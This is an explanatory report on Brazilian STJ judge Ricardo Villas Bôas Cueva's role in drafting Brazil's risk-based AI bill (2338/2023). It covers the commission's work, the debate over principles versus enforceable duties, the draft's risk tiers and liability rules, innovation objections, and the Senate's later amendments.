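# Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva's public statements in favour of a risk-based AI law for Brazil

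## Cueva, the commission of jurists and the bill

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva is a judge of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the country's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law. Brazilian records call him Ministro Cueva because STJ judges have the title "minister". In 2022 he chaired a commission of 18 legal experts whom the Senate had asked to draft a law on artificial intelligence. Their text became the basis of Bill 2338/2023, which would regulate AI by risk, placing heavier duties on those who build or use AI for purposes that could do more harm. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024. Two years later the bill was still pending in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

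Cueva has no vote on the bill. He worked on the draft with Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, and 16 others. Mendes was the rapporteur, responsible for turning the group's work into a text. The draft and his colleagues' statements do not necessarily reflect Cueva's own views on a risk-based law.

Cueva still works on AI at his own court, where he is vice-president of the committee on information technology, AI and cybersecurity, according to the minutes of its meeting on 13 May 2026 (STJ, *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética*, 2026). The committee discussed a case in the news of people hiding commands inside documents to manipulate AI systems, and agreed that the court needs rules on outside AI tools. The minutes attribute none of these remarks to Cueva, so they are not evidence of his views. In an interview with Campos a few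 weeks later, *Os tribunais precisam dar respostas instantâneas contra as fake news* (2026), Luis Felipe Salomão, then the court's vice-president, praised Cueva's grasp of the subject and identified him as chair of the commission behind the bill.

### Why the Senate set up the commission

By early 2022 the Senate had three AI bills before it: 5.051/2019, 21/2020 and 872/2021. Bill 21/2020, which consisted mainly of principles, was the furthest advanced. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck had proposed it, the Chamber had passed it, and it reached the Senate's agenda on 3 February 2022, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020). On 17 February, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco created the commission of jurists. Its formal task was limited to helping prepare a "substitute", a single text that senators could adopt in place of the three bills.

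Pacheco had flu on the day of the first meeting, 30 March 2022, so Senator Eduardo Gomes gave the Senate's reasons for the commission. Gomes asked who should be legally responsible for an event that an AI system causes or mediates, and how to fight the discriminatory potential of facial recognition. He expected the jurists' knowledge of Brazilian and foreign law to make the senators' assessment more technical. Cueva then took the chair from Gomes. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he presented the commission's task as a continuation of legislative work that the Chamber had begun, and promised to use the hearings that deputies had already held.

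By the end, the commission's members differed slightly on how their text related to the Chamber's bill. Fabrício de Mota Alves, a lawyer on the commission, called the Chamber's proposal interesting but thought the new text had perhaps even greater legitimacy, because the commission had listened to so many people. Cueva did not make this comparison in his opening or closing speech.

### Eight months of work

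Gomes described the members as people from universities, legal practice and the public service. Alongside Cueva, Mendes and Alves, the members were Georges Abboud, Estela Aranha, Bruno Bioni, Frederico D'Almeida, Danilo Doneda, Ana Frazão, Clara Iglesias Keller, Juliano Maranhão, Claudia Lima Marques, Filipe Medon, Victor Marcel Pinheiro, Wederson Siqueira, Thiago Sombra, Mariana Valente and Miriam Wimmer. Wimmer also represented the national data protection authority. Doneda died before the commission finished, and several colleagues dedicated the result to him.

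The Senate had given the group 120 days, which Cueva called a very short time. Members approved rules and a work plan at the first meeting and went almost straight into public hearings. Cueva later went through the whole timetable, and his account survives in Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the transcript of the closing meeting. There were twelve panels over four days:

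- On 28 April, speakers dealt with what counts as AI, with models of regulation, and with the principles a law might rest on.
- On 29 April they took up economic benefits and the experience of particular sectors, such as policing and industry. The last panel of the day was about grading risks, and about which risks might be unacceptable altogether.
- On 12 May the subjects were bias and discrimination, the reliability of systems, and people's rights to an explanation and to human review.
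- On 13 May the panels covered civil liability, the choice of a supervisory body, and tools meant to help innovation, such as codes of ethics and good practice.

The commission also invited written comments and received 102, from civil society, government bodies, universities, companies and individuals. On 18 May members reviewed the hearings and split into five subgroups. One worked on concepts and principles, another on rights and governance rules, and a third on risk categories and the algorithmic impact assessment. This assessment is a documented study of how a system could harm people's rights and the measures taken against that harm. The fourth subgroup handled incentives for innovation, and the fifth handled supervision. An international seminar on 9 and 10 June had seven panels on how other countries were approaching the same problems, including one on risk-based regulation.

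The commission's original deadline was in late July, but on 14 July it got another 120 days. Members approved their text on 1 December and delivered it on 6 December 2022. The draft had just over 40 articles and was part of a report that Alves said was more than 900 pages long.

Cueva spent most of the closing speech on this chronology. He called the recital tedious but said it showed the breadth and depth of the work. A few minutes later, he told members that they had voiced their opinions "intensely" in the internal meetings and "very little" in the public ones, and Marques agreed. This remark is more useful than the chronology for tracing Cueva's views. On the first day, Frazão had predicted that the group would share its goals and disagree about how to reach them. If she was right, most of that disagreement happened in the internal meetings, which left no public transcript.

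The draft's articles are good evidence of what Cueva could accept as chair, but much weaker evidence of what he would have argued for. Mendes thanked him for a consensual style of leadership and stressed that the members had reached the text unanimously. Alves called it the average position of the people in the room, and Sombra, another lawyer in the group, spoke of a compromise among very different people. Cueva did not go through the articles one by one when he handed them over. He referred listeners to the report, where he said the commission had justified all its political and technical choices.

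### The bill in Congress

Pacheco introduced Bill 2338/2023 from the commission's draft in 2023. The Senate then gave it to a temporary committee of senators, with Carlos Viana as chair and Gomes, who had installed the jurists, as rapporteur. (This was a committee of politicians. Cueva's commission had ended with the delivery.)

Gomes rewrote the text several times. The committee put off a vote on 9 July 2024, and in September it heard industry groups and others on self-regulation. Senators filed 47 amendments on 2 December alone, three days before the committee voted, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). A later Senate transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), confirms that the total by then was 197. Gomes accepted 27 in full and more than 50 in part.

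Some of these changes weaken the duties that the bill would impose. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* describes the version of 28 November 2024 as a retreat from stricter obligations for high-risk activities. It reports that Gomes also removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs, at the request of the National Confederation of Industries. Bioni founded Data Privacy Brasil, so the organisation has a stake in the original draft, and industry would no doubt describe the same edits as corrections. But the deletions are specific, and they make the Senate's text noticeably different from the one Cueva delivered.

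The committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024 by a symbolic vote, one without a roll call, after a deal between the party groups, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported. The full Senate passed it five days later. Senators had filed another 45 amendments for that session, but they withdrew 14 and the Senate rejected the rest. Four senators recorded their opposition. In the same vote, the Senate archived the three older bills that the jurists had set out to replace, including Bill 21/2020.

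The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. In April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee to consider it, with 33 full members and one further seat that rotates among the smaller parties, under Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025). Deputy Luisa Canziani became chair and Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro rapporteur. They planned hearings from June to September 2025, followed by a report and a vote, according to Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025). The hearings took place, but civil society groups soon began to worry about the next step. In Transparência Brasil's *Open letter*, they asked Ribeiro to publish his text early enough for others to study it.

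The committee held a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November, which Carneiro and Fernandes summarised in *Informação Técnica*. It seems to have stopped meeting after that. In August 2026, Interspace Music, a music site relaying the public news agency Agência Brasil, reported that the committee had not met since November 2025.

Two promised voting dates passed in the meantime. Ribeiro had spoken of a committee vote by early May 2026, according to AI CERTs, a training vendor and a relatively weak source. The June promise is better documented. At a conference in Lisbon early that month, Motta announced that he would put the bill to a vote before the end of June, and Campos asked Salomão about it in the interview of 4 June. By 9 June Motta had backed away from that date, saying that the Chamber was still working on its text and that progress depended on prior talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia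 votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July the trade press expected no vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) complained of a regulatory vacuum for companies.

People close to the bill disagree about the cause. Salomão blamed resistance from some of the digital platform companies. Samira de Castro, who heads the national federation of journalists, told Agência Brasil that the technology lobby wanted the bill's copyright provisions removed. Both of them want the law, and neither gave evidence for their claim, but Motta's explanation fits the procedure. Under the Brazilian Constitution, a bill that the second house amends goes back to the first, so without an agreement the senators could undo the deputies' changes. His explanation also fits the fact that Ribeiro had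 not finished his report, though lobbying could still be why the report was taking so long.

On 1 October 2026, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. It was still there on 5 November, after the elections, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). In early December the Chamber passed a different technology law, on competition in digital markets, which Motta celebrated on 3 December, as Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* reported. No report of a vote on Bill 2338/2023 had appeared by that date. Brazil will most likely end 2026 without the law that Cueva's commission drafted four years earlier.

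### When Cueva spoke about the law

The record of Cueva's statements is thin and covers three occasions. On 30 March 2022 he opened the commission's first meeting with a speech on the task ahead, which the Senado Federal transcript gives word for word. It is the fullest statement of his own thinking among the three. On 6 December 2022 he presided over the delivery of the draft. The Senado Federal also published a full transcript of that meeting, but it lasted only about 25 minutes and most of what he said concerned procedure. On 20 March 2023 the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institute, held an event on the proposed law. FGV Conhecimento's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, a preliminary programme marked as subject to change, lists Cueva for the opening, the closing and the chair of a panel on the rights of people affected by AI, but it contains none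 of his words. Cueva may well have said more in lectures, interviews or print since then. Both transcripts date from 2022, before Bill 2338/2023 existed, so they can show what he thought a Brazilian AI law should do, but not whether he supports the version that the Senate passed or the one that Ribeiro is writing.

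## Binding rules or principles alone

An AI law can set only general aims, such as requiring AI systems to be fair and transparent, and leave companies, courts and regulators to work out what that means in practice. It can also go further and give people specific rights, place duties on whoever builds or uses a system, name an authority to enforce them and set penalties. If a company screens job applicants with software, a law of principles would forbid it to discriminate, but an applicant who suspected discrimination would have to persuade a judge of what fairness requires of a ranking algorithm. A law of binding rules might require the company to test the software for bias before using it, and an authority could fine it for skipping the test even if no applicant sued.

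Rules and principles both become law once Congress passes them, and most bills mix the two. Brazilians call a text that leans heavily on principles *principiológico*, and Bill 21/2020 was their standard example.

### What the Chamber's bill contained

The Chamber passed Bill 21/2020 in September 2021 under an urgency procedure. According to the Senado Federal transcript of the commission's first meeting, on 30 March 2022, the bill's author, Eduardo Bismarck, said that he and his colleagues had deliberately chosen principles with a few parameters over a bill that tried to foresee everything AI might involve. They also wanted the law to help Brazil produce patents and university research.

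Cueva described the bill in more detail on 9 June 2022, in his speech opening the commission's international seminar (Senado Federal, *Ata da 7ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). By his account the bill aimed to encourage innovation, gave priority to self-regulation and good practice, and put human beings and their fundamental rights at the centre. It banned nothing outright and did not fix in advance which uses were high-risk, because its supporters expected sector rules and self-regulation to keep up better with the technology. Various public bodies would step in where needed, and no single authority would oversee all AI systems. Someone harmed by a system would normally have to prove that another person was at fault.

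Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022) quotes one of the bill's more precise provisions, the sole paragraph of Article 2, which excludes automation "guided exclusively by predefined programming parameters" if the system cannot "learn to perceive, interpret and interact with the external environment". A program that refused people a benefit by applying fixed rules would therefore fall outside the law, however much harm it did.

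Frederico D'Almeida, a Senate legislative consultant and member of the commission, wrote the note as a draft summary of the written comments sent to the commission. Opinion on the principles-only approach split largely by type of organisation. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which represents digital rights groups, thought the text might be an insufficient set of principles with no effective way to put them into practice. A research centre on the judiciary at the Fundação Getulio Vargas objected that the text did not assign responsibilities clearly or set penalties. Most business groups, including the banking federation and the software companies' association, praised the approach. Individual contributors were divided.

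### From a hard choice to a criticism

In his speech at the first meeting, Cueva treated whether to regulate and how to regulate as separate questions. On the first, he said that the initial phase of hesitation was in some way over. He pointed to the existing bills and said that Bismarck's had already taken Brazil past that phase. Here he was describing what Congress had done, without arguing that it was right.

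He was much more tentative about how to regulate. He said there were "some difficult choices" to make about how far the regulation should rest on principles. He also thought it risky to answer questions that nobody had yet formulated, since the technology was still young, even though some sectors were already using it. Taken alone, that warning favours a short law of principles, because a detailed law is more likely to address the wrong questions. But he then said that the European Union's work on risk was nevertheless relevant, and he left the choice open.

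Some of his colleagues already wanted the law to contain more than principles. Clara Iglesias Keller called for substantive and procedural rights, and ways for people to contest the use of a system. Filipe Medon warned against a law that merely repeated principles from international documents without concrete measures against problems such as algorithmic discrimination. Ana Frazão took up Cueva's point about unknown questions and recommended that the commission work in that spirit.

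On 18 May 2022 Mendes summed up the public hearings for the commission. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), she found broad agreement among about 60 speakers that Brazil needed both general principles and concrete rules and procedures to carry them out. Cueva congratulated her on a complete, precise and clear account and invited members to send her additions. He was praising a summary of what other people had said, which does not show that he agreed with her conclusion.

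Three weeks later, in the seminar speech, he went further, saying that critics had attacked Bill 21/2020 "not without reason" for its markedly principles-based character. He described its norms as vague and ambiguous and said it lacked criteria for applying them to concrete cases. He himself also criticised the bill's liability rule, saying that making fault the primary basis would create more uncertainty than was advisable and ran against the trend elsewhere. He attributed the idea of compulsory insurance backed by a compensation fund to "some critics" and did not say whether he shared it.

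This is Cueva's clearest traceable statement on the question, and in it he rejects relying on principles alone. He objected that norms were too vague to apply, so he presumably wanted more definite ones, but he did not call in the speech for an authority with power to fine or for any particular duty on companies. He also opened the speech by saying that the fear that early state intervention could inhibit innovation was well founded. The commission's draft included both an authority and duties six months later, and he presided over its unanimous approval. He therefore very likely accepted binding rules, though the detailed case for them comes mostly from other people.

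### The 2026 book

Cueva later edited *Inteligência Artificial* (2026), a collection of 37 chapters on the regulation of AI, with Bioni, Alves and Mendes. The book closed for press on 9 September 2025, nine months after the Senate vote. Mendes, Beatriz Kira and Cueva wrote Chapter 12, on the foundations and structure of Bill 2338/2023.

So he was still working on the bill well after the Senate had amended the commission's text, and the chapter is the natural place to look for his considered view of it. But the chapter's existence is weak evidence on the question here. Judging by its title, it explains the bill, which a lawyer can do without defending every part of it. Three people signed the chapter, so even a firm endorsement would be a joint one. Editing the book doesn't imply a position either, since it also includes a chapter by Marcelo Crespo on how to regulate AI without sabotaging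 the future. It was former Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco who wrote in the preface that regulatory weight should be proportional to danger.

### The argument for enforceable duties

The case for binding rules, drawn from several speakers, starts from broad agreement on what AI systems should be like. That agreement alone does not help someone injured by an AI system, so the law must add enforceable duties.

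On 30 March Cueva said that there was already a "relative consensus" on five principles, which match those of the OECD. He added that studies showed basic agreement on an ethical core for the regulation, including privacy, accountability, non-discrimination and human control of the technology. Hardly anyone in the Brazilian debate disputes these principles. The business groups that liked Bill 21/2020 did so because it stated principles.

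The claim about injured people comes mainly from Cueva's colleagues. Medon said at the first meeting that the focus should be full reparation for victims, and that the people behind AI systems must not escape responsibility. Cueva came closest to this when he complained that nobody could apply the Chamber's norms to concrete cases. His complaint supports their claim, because a court that cannot tell what a norm requires will struggle to find a breach of it. But he was talking about the quality of the text and did not mention victims' remedies in that sentence.

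The claim is too strong as stated. Even Bill 21/2020 gave compensation to someone who could prove fault, and Brazil already had general laws on data protection and the internet. Abranet, an association of internet companies, argued in its written comment that these laws contained solid principles that already applied to AI, and that a new statute might duplicate or contradict them. A better version of the claim is that fault can be hard to prove and compensation comes only after the harm. Applicants rejected by a program, for example, may never learn that a program was involved, let alone be able to show who was careless.

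Mendes reasoned similarly. In her summary of 18 May, she said that principles can guide judges very well but are not always as useful to developers and the private sector, who need to know what to do before anyone sues them. The law therefore needed duties that applied beforehand as well as compensation after the event. She cited one speaker, the researcher Maria Cecília Oliveira, who had pointed out that none of the three bills before the Senate set out a procedure for assessing risk. IAPP's *Brazil's AI commission to deliver final report* reported that, when the draft was ready, Mendes described it as resting on individual rights, risk assessment and governance measures for companies.

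A defender of Bill 21/2020 could accept the argument up to this point and still reject the conclusion, because industry codes also give companies practical guidance and sector regulators can write rules for banks or hospitals as problems appear. Keller had answered part of this objection in March. She said that specialists advise against self-regulation where fundamental rights are at stake, and that the existence of a rule does not show that anyone complies with it. She was open to hybrid arrangements that varied with the sector and the degree of risk. Miriam Wimmer, another member, also wanted room for codes of conduct alongside the law. The disagreement was over whether voluntary measures would be enough without an enforceable minimum, and Mendes and Keller thought they would not. I have found no statement in which Cueva draws the conclusion in those terms.

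### Whether detailed law ages too quickly

Senators were still arguing about this after the draft arrived. A Senado Federal transcript shows that their committee put the principles-based approach first on the list of topics for one of its hearings. On 24 April 2024 its chair, Carlos Viana, argued for caution by comparing AI law to environmental legislation, which he said is already late whenever Congress passes it because industry has moved on to new chemicals and products. He said the terms used for AI would likewise be different in three or five years, so a rigid law would only get in the way. His remarks are in Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024).

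Viana wanted clear rights for individuals as well as principles, and concluded that legislators had a duty to keep modernising the law. But his comparison counts more against a detailed law than a general one, and the lawyer Pedro Ramos had already applied it to Bill 2338/2023. In RedeGN's 2023 article *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, Ramos called the bill excessively detailed and argued that a list of high-risk uses in the body of the law could soon be out of date.

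The commission's draft addresses the point about the list by letting the supervisory authority update the high-risk uses, so it can respond to a newly discovered danger without waiting for Congress. At the April meeting Senator Marcos Pontes, a former science minister, defended a similar division of labour. He thought that the protection of individuals, the responsibilities of developers and operators, and the method of grading risk could still stand in ten years, but that the technical analysis of which uses were risky needed constant review, because a low-risk use today could become high-risk tomorrow.

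The updating power does not cover the definition of AI, to which Viana's worry about terms applies most directly. On this point, the Chamber's bill is arguably more fragile than the commission's draft. In a joint comment, the AI ethics society AIRES and the Catholic university PUCRS noted that the bill's wording left out systems that do not learn, and systems based on logic and search, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. The commission's draft used a wider definition, reported by MundoCoop: a computer system with varying degrees of autonomy, designed to infer how to reach a given set of objectives. Ramos, however, considers the definitions in Bill 21/2020 open and likely to stay relevant.

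Later events partly support Viana. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before the commission approved its text, so the members finished their work without seeing how the public would use such a system. *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (Jornal de Brasília, 19 November 2026) listed the bill among the government's priorities for the end of the year. A text containing only principles would have left less to revise in the four years since the draft, but it would also have given people less protection while Congress decided what to revise.

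There is no record of Cueva answering Viana. Two years before the senator spoke, Cueva had made a similar point in his own warning about unasked questions. He knew that the Chamber had left high-risk uses undefined for this reason, but he still criticised the bill as too vague.

### Whether the commission explained why it started again

Ramos also complained that the commission had chosen to write a new bill from scratch without justifying its reasons, "at least" in its final report. He is a partner in a law firm with technology clients and sits on the advisory board of the Brazilian branch of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, one of the groups that had praised the principles-based approach. But he also criticised the Chamber's text, which he called very broad and said neglected bias and discrimination, and he judged the commission's bill the most complete of those before the Senate.

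The complaint has some force against Cueva in particular, because he had promised to continue the Chamber's work and the commission then delivered a very different kind of text. The commission's mandate allowed it to replace the Chamber's bill but did not by itself justify doing so.

In his speech of 9 June, Cueva publicly criticised the Chamber's text for its vague norms, its lack of criteria for concrete cases and its poor liability rule. He said that Pacheco had created the commission in view of these uncertainties. Mendes had said publicly on 18 May that the hearings showed a need to go beyond the existing bills. Anyone who followed the meetings could have learned, well before the commission finished its own text, why it was moving away from the Chamber's.

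Ramos's narrower point is that the final report gives no reasons for this choice. That is harder to dismiss with speeches, since senators and deputies would naturally look for the explanation in the document that came with the draft. Cueva himself had referred listeners to the report for the commission's reasons.

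## Duties scaled to risk, and the worry about innovation

The commission tied legal duties to what an AI system is used for. A program that ranks job applicants would be subject to more duties than one that sorts holiday photos, even if both ran on the same technology. Mendes explained the scheme on 1 December 2022, when members approved the text. The scheme's articles appear in the Senado Federal's published version of Bill 2338/2023, as Pacheco introduced it. According to a later Senado Federal report, the bill used the commission's draft "in large measure", and it matches Mendes's account on the main points below.

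### How the draft sorts AI systems

The draft places duties on suppliers, who develop an AI system for the market or for their own service, and on operators, who use one in a non-personal activity. Before a system goes on sale or into service, its supplier must make a preliminary assessment of its risk. Mendes called this simple, because the supplier only has to check whether the system's purpose is on a list. A supplier who decides that a system is not high-risk must keep a record of the assessment. The supervisory authority can later reclassify the system and penalise a supplier whose assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

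The draft forbids three uses because of their excessive risk:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to behave in ways harmful to their health or safety
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, such as age or disability, to the same effect
- general scores with which public bodies rank people by social behaviour or personality, and so decide their access to services, where this is illegitimate or disproportionate.

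The draft allows the police to use live facial recognition only if Congress passes a separate federal law and a judge authorises the use for a particular prosecution. Even then, the police could use it only for crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, for crimes in progress, or to find victims and missing people.

The high-risk list has 14 entries, including hiring, school admissions, welfare eligibility, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, court decisions and border control. Mendes said the commission had made the list closed so that companies could be sure what counted as high-risk. But the authority could still add any use that met one of nine criteria, one of which covers any system that might impair people's rights or their use of a service. The authority would first have to consult the public and the sector's regulator, and study the likely effects.

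A few duties apply to all suppliers and operators, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI, managing data to prevent discrimination, and keeping systems secure. High-risk systems also need:

- documentation of how they work and of the decisions behind their design
- automatic logs of their operation
- tests of reliability and accuracy
- checks for bias in the data, and an inclusive development team
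- technical means of explaining their results
- human supervisors who can overrule or stop them.

Companies must also have an algorithmic impact assessment, in which experts with functional independence record the known and foreseeable risks, the benefits, the likelihood and severity of harm, and the measures taken against it. The authority receives the assessment, the public can read its conclusions except for trade secrets, and the company must keep it up to date for as long as the system is in use. The authority could impose a fine of up to 50 million reais for each breach of the law, and a company's fine also could not exceed 2% of its group's Brazilian revenue.

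People's rights do not depend on a system's risk category. Mendes stressed that being affected by the system is enough. Anyone affected can demand information beforehand, an explanation of a result, and fair treatment. They can contest a result or ask for human review only if the result has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests.

Under the draft, liability for harm also depends on the system's risk. Suppliers and operators of high-risk and forbidden systems are strictly liable, so they must pay for their share of the harm even if they were careful. For all other systems the draft presumes fault, so the company has to show that it was not to blame.

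The draft also contains measures to help innovation. The authority could authorise regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules, though participants would remain liable for any harm to others. It could also set lighter requirements for small firms and start-ups. A copyright exception would let research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries mine text and data for AI. It would also cover other analytical uses if the user has lawful access to the works, does not communicate them to the public and does not unjustifiably harm their owners' interests.

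### A credit score and a music recommender

Suppose a bank builds a program to score loan applicants, and a streaming service builds one to suggest songs. Each company is both supplier and operator of its own system.

| | Bank's credit score | Music recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory. Credit scoring is on the list, so the system is high-risk | Compulsory. The system is not high-risk, and the service keeps the record |
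| Further duties | The general duties, plus an impact assessment, documentation, logs, tests, bias checks, explainability and human supervision | The general duties on transparency, data and security |
| Explanation | Free, within 15 days, with one possible extension of 15 days | The same |
| Contesting a result and human review | Yes, since a refused loan significantly affects the applicant | Only if a recommendation significantly affects someone |
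| Liability for harm | Strict | Presumed fault |

An applicant the bank turned down could ask which data it had used, where they came from and how much weight they carried. If the score was based on a debt the applicant had already repaid, they could have the record corrected and ask a person to reconsider. A listener could ask why the service kept suggesting sad songs, but could hardly insist that an employee review the playlist. A musician whose songs the program never suggested might have a better case, because the musician could lose income.

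The difference in liability may be smaller than it looks. Mendes pointed out that Brazil's Consumer Defence Code, which already imposes strict liability, would continue to govern consumer relations. Borrowers and paying subscribers are usually consumers, so the new rule would do more for a rejected job applicant, who is not the employer's customer.

### Cueva on erring in either direction

Cueva left the explanation of all this to Mendes, but after the vote on 1 December he recalled a fear that the members might "err for less or err for more", according to the Senado Federal transcript. He thought they had now reached a consensus on difficult and complex matters. At the closing meeting five days later, which Senado Federal also transcribed, he said they all hoped to have erred "neither for more nor for less". He described the aim of their work as "an embryo of regulation".

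He presumably meant too little and too much regulation, but he did not define either, and neither remark mentions innovation. He took the fear of inhibiting innovation seriously in his speech of 9 June, which suggests that he meant erring "for more" to include harming innovation. But he was expressing a hope, and he does not claim in either December transcript that the law would leave innovation unharmed.

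The consensus he mentioned may also have been less complete than it sounded. Mendes told the same meeting that the text was unanimous, with no dissent. A month later, Palhares and Villela (2023), writing for the law firm BMA in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*, reported that members had not been unanimous on civil liability. They attributed this to the complexity of the subject and to existing rules in laws such as the Consumer Defence Code.

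Both accounts can be true, because people can vote for a whole text while disliking one chapter. Medon said on 1 December that the consensus came out of months of major discussions. Palhares and Villela do not name the members who disagreed. The draft moved away from the fault-based rule that Cueva had criticised in June, but it is unclear from this whether he wanted strict liability for high-risk systems or would have accepted a less strict rule.

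### Whether the duties would hold back innovation

Mendes and Bioni made a fuller case than Cueva. On 1 December Mendes argued that reducing the risks of AI also gives those who develop and use it more legal certainty, which benefits both the market and the public. On 6 December Bioni said that the draft helped to dispel some supposed trade-offs. In his view, a law could protect people affected by automated decisions while making the rules predictable, and its governance tools could support innovation. Pacheco's written justification for the bill goes further and starts from the premise that there is no trade-off between protecting rights and creating new value chains.

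The argument is plausible, and some in industry accept part of it. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, wrote that the lack of a specific AI law creates legal uncertainty. But predictable duties can still be expensive, so the argument works only if companies gain more from knowing the rules than they lose by following them. Neither Mendes nor Bioni gave figures for this in December.

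Patricia Peck, a lawyer, doubted that the bill would provide that certainty. In *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA*, a presentation for a Senate hearing, she noted that AI investments are long-term and that a company could not rule out a later reclassification of its system. She also found the wording of the bans too open. The risk of reclassification is a real drawback of the updating power. The authority would have to consult before adding a use to the list, which would give companies some warning, but it could reclassify an individual system after only notifying its supplier.

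Senator Marcos Pontes, vice-chair of the Senate committee according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 2ª Reunião* (2023), said that not using AI was riskier than using it. In Senado Federal's transcript of the 24 April 2024 meeting, he argued that other countries would develop the technology anyway and Brazil would end up depending on theirs. He added that Brazilians could not control the dangers of systems they did not know how to build and operate.

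This is a good argument against discouraging AI in general, but it is weaker against the draft, which forbids three uses and places only light duties on most others. Pontes praised the bill's method of grading risk at that meeting. Four months earlier he had proposed a very different text. Mendes and Kira (2023), in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, reported that his text removed the chapters on rights and governance as well as the impact assessment, which they called "the foundation of any risk-based approach". Mendes was defending her own draft, but the objection is sound, because a system's risk category matters little if no duties follow from it.

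*IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais* (2025), a presentation given at the Chamber on 9 September, warned that the bill's copyright rules would burden small companies as well as large ones. Disclosing training data could expose a start-up's main competitive advantage, and paying rights holders for data mining would make AI more expensive to develop. These concerns are specific and credible, but they arise from Articles 62 to 65 of the Senate's text, not from its risk categories. The commission's own data-mining exception was arguably more generous to commercial developers.

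The same presentation compared Europe, which has four of the world's 50 largest technology companies, with the United States, which has 35. The EU AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, so it cannot have caused that gap. At most, the figures are evidence against Europe's earlier approach to regulation, and differences in capital and market size could also explain them.

Serra, Scafuto and Serra Vieira (2025) made a more careful case in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, published in the journal BAR. They compared regulatory documents from eight jurisdictions, looking at law, technical design, markets and social norms, and concluded that adaptive, sector-by-sector models such as those of the United Kingdom and Chile support innovation better. They expected Brazil's bill to raise barriers for start-ups, because documentation and human oversight cost money and because the country's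 data protection authority is short of funds and technical staff. They recommended phasing in the rules. Their point about the authority's capacity is the strongest of these objections, since a sandbox or an exemption for small firms is of little use if the authority lacks the staff to run it.

Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) had already replied to such critics that July in a newspaper article, *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*. They wrote that the Senate's version relies on existing sector regulators, which should lower the costs of adjustment over time. They also stressed that the burden would be uneven: an AI system that controls irrigation on a farm would need no impact assessment, while one that decides who receives welfare would face much stricter requirements. As an example of regulation and innovation going together, they cited Pix, Brazil's popular instant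 payment system, which grew out of collaboration between the central bank and financial institutions.

The irrigation example shows that the bill does not burden all AI equally, but it offers no reassurance to a start-up whose only product is a hiring tool. Pix is weaker evidence, because the central bank created the system and runs it. Its success shows that a public body can innovate, but it does not show that private developers can thrive under compliance duties.

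Nobody can directly measure the bill's effect on innovation before it is in force. Serra and colleagues compared documents, which can reveal likely obstacles but not how many companies would give up a product or how much the rest would spend. Mendes and Bioni do not measure the effect either. It is reasonable to expect some cost for small suppliers of high-risk systems and very little for most others, but the size of that cost is unknown.

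### What the Senate changed

The Senate kept the division into forbidden, high-risk and other uses, the impact assessment for high-risk systems, and the authority's power to identify new high-risk uses. These details come mainly from Data Privacy Brasil's analysis of the version the committee approved on 5 December 2024.

The draft's most basic duty was that every supplier make a preliminary assessment, but under the Senate's Article 12, as quoted by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a company "may" make one. Senator Mecias de Jesus had proposed an amendment to make it even clearer that the assessment was voluntary, according to a Senado Federal document. A company that skips the assessment would still have to meet the duties for high-risk systems if its product were high-risk, but the authority might have no record to check against.

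The Senate also narrowed people's rights. The rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination still apply at every risk level, but the rights to an explanation, to contest a result and to human review now cover only high-risk systems. The Senate replaced the 15-day limit for explanations with a "reasonable" time. It added conditions to several entries on the high-risk list. Software for school admissions, for example, counts as high-risk only if it is a determining factor in the selection.

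Companies also gained more freedom over the impact assessment. They can choose their own method, and later regulations will determine when they must share the result with a regulator. Senator Laércio Oliveira had complained in a Senate amendment that requiring the assessment from both developers and users of a system was excessively bureaucratic. The committee's text partly addresses this complaint by adjusting the duty to each company's role.

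Some late deletions removed text that senators had added. To get the bill through committee, Gomes removed an article requiring developers to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks before commercial release, as Brasil de Fato reported. He also dropped risks to the integrity of information from the criteria for classifying a system as high-risk.

In other areas the Senate was stricter than the commission. It banned autonomous weapons, systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material, and predictions of crime from someone's personality or past behaviour. The commission had treated such predictions as high-risk but lawful. The Senate also required labels on synthetic content. It generally banned live facial recognition, but added new exceptions for recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants.

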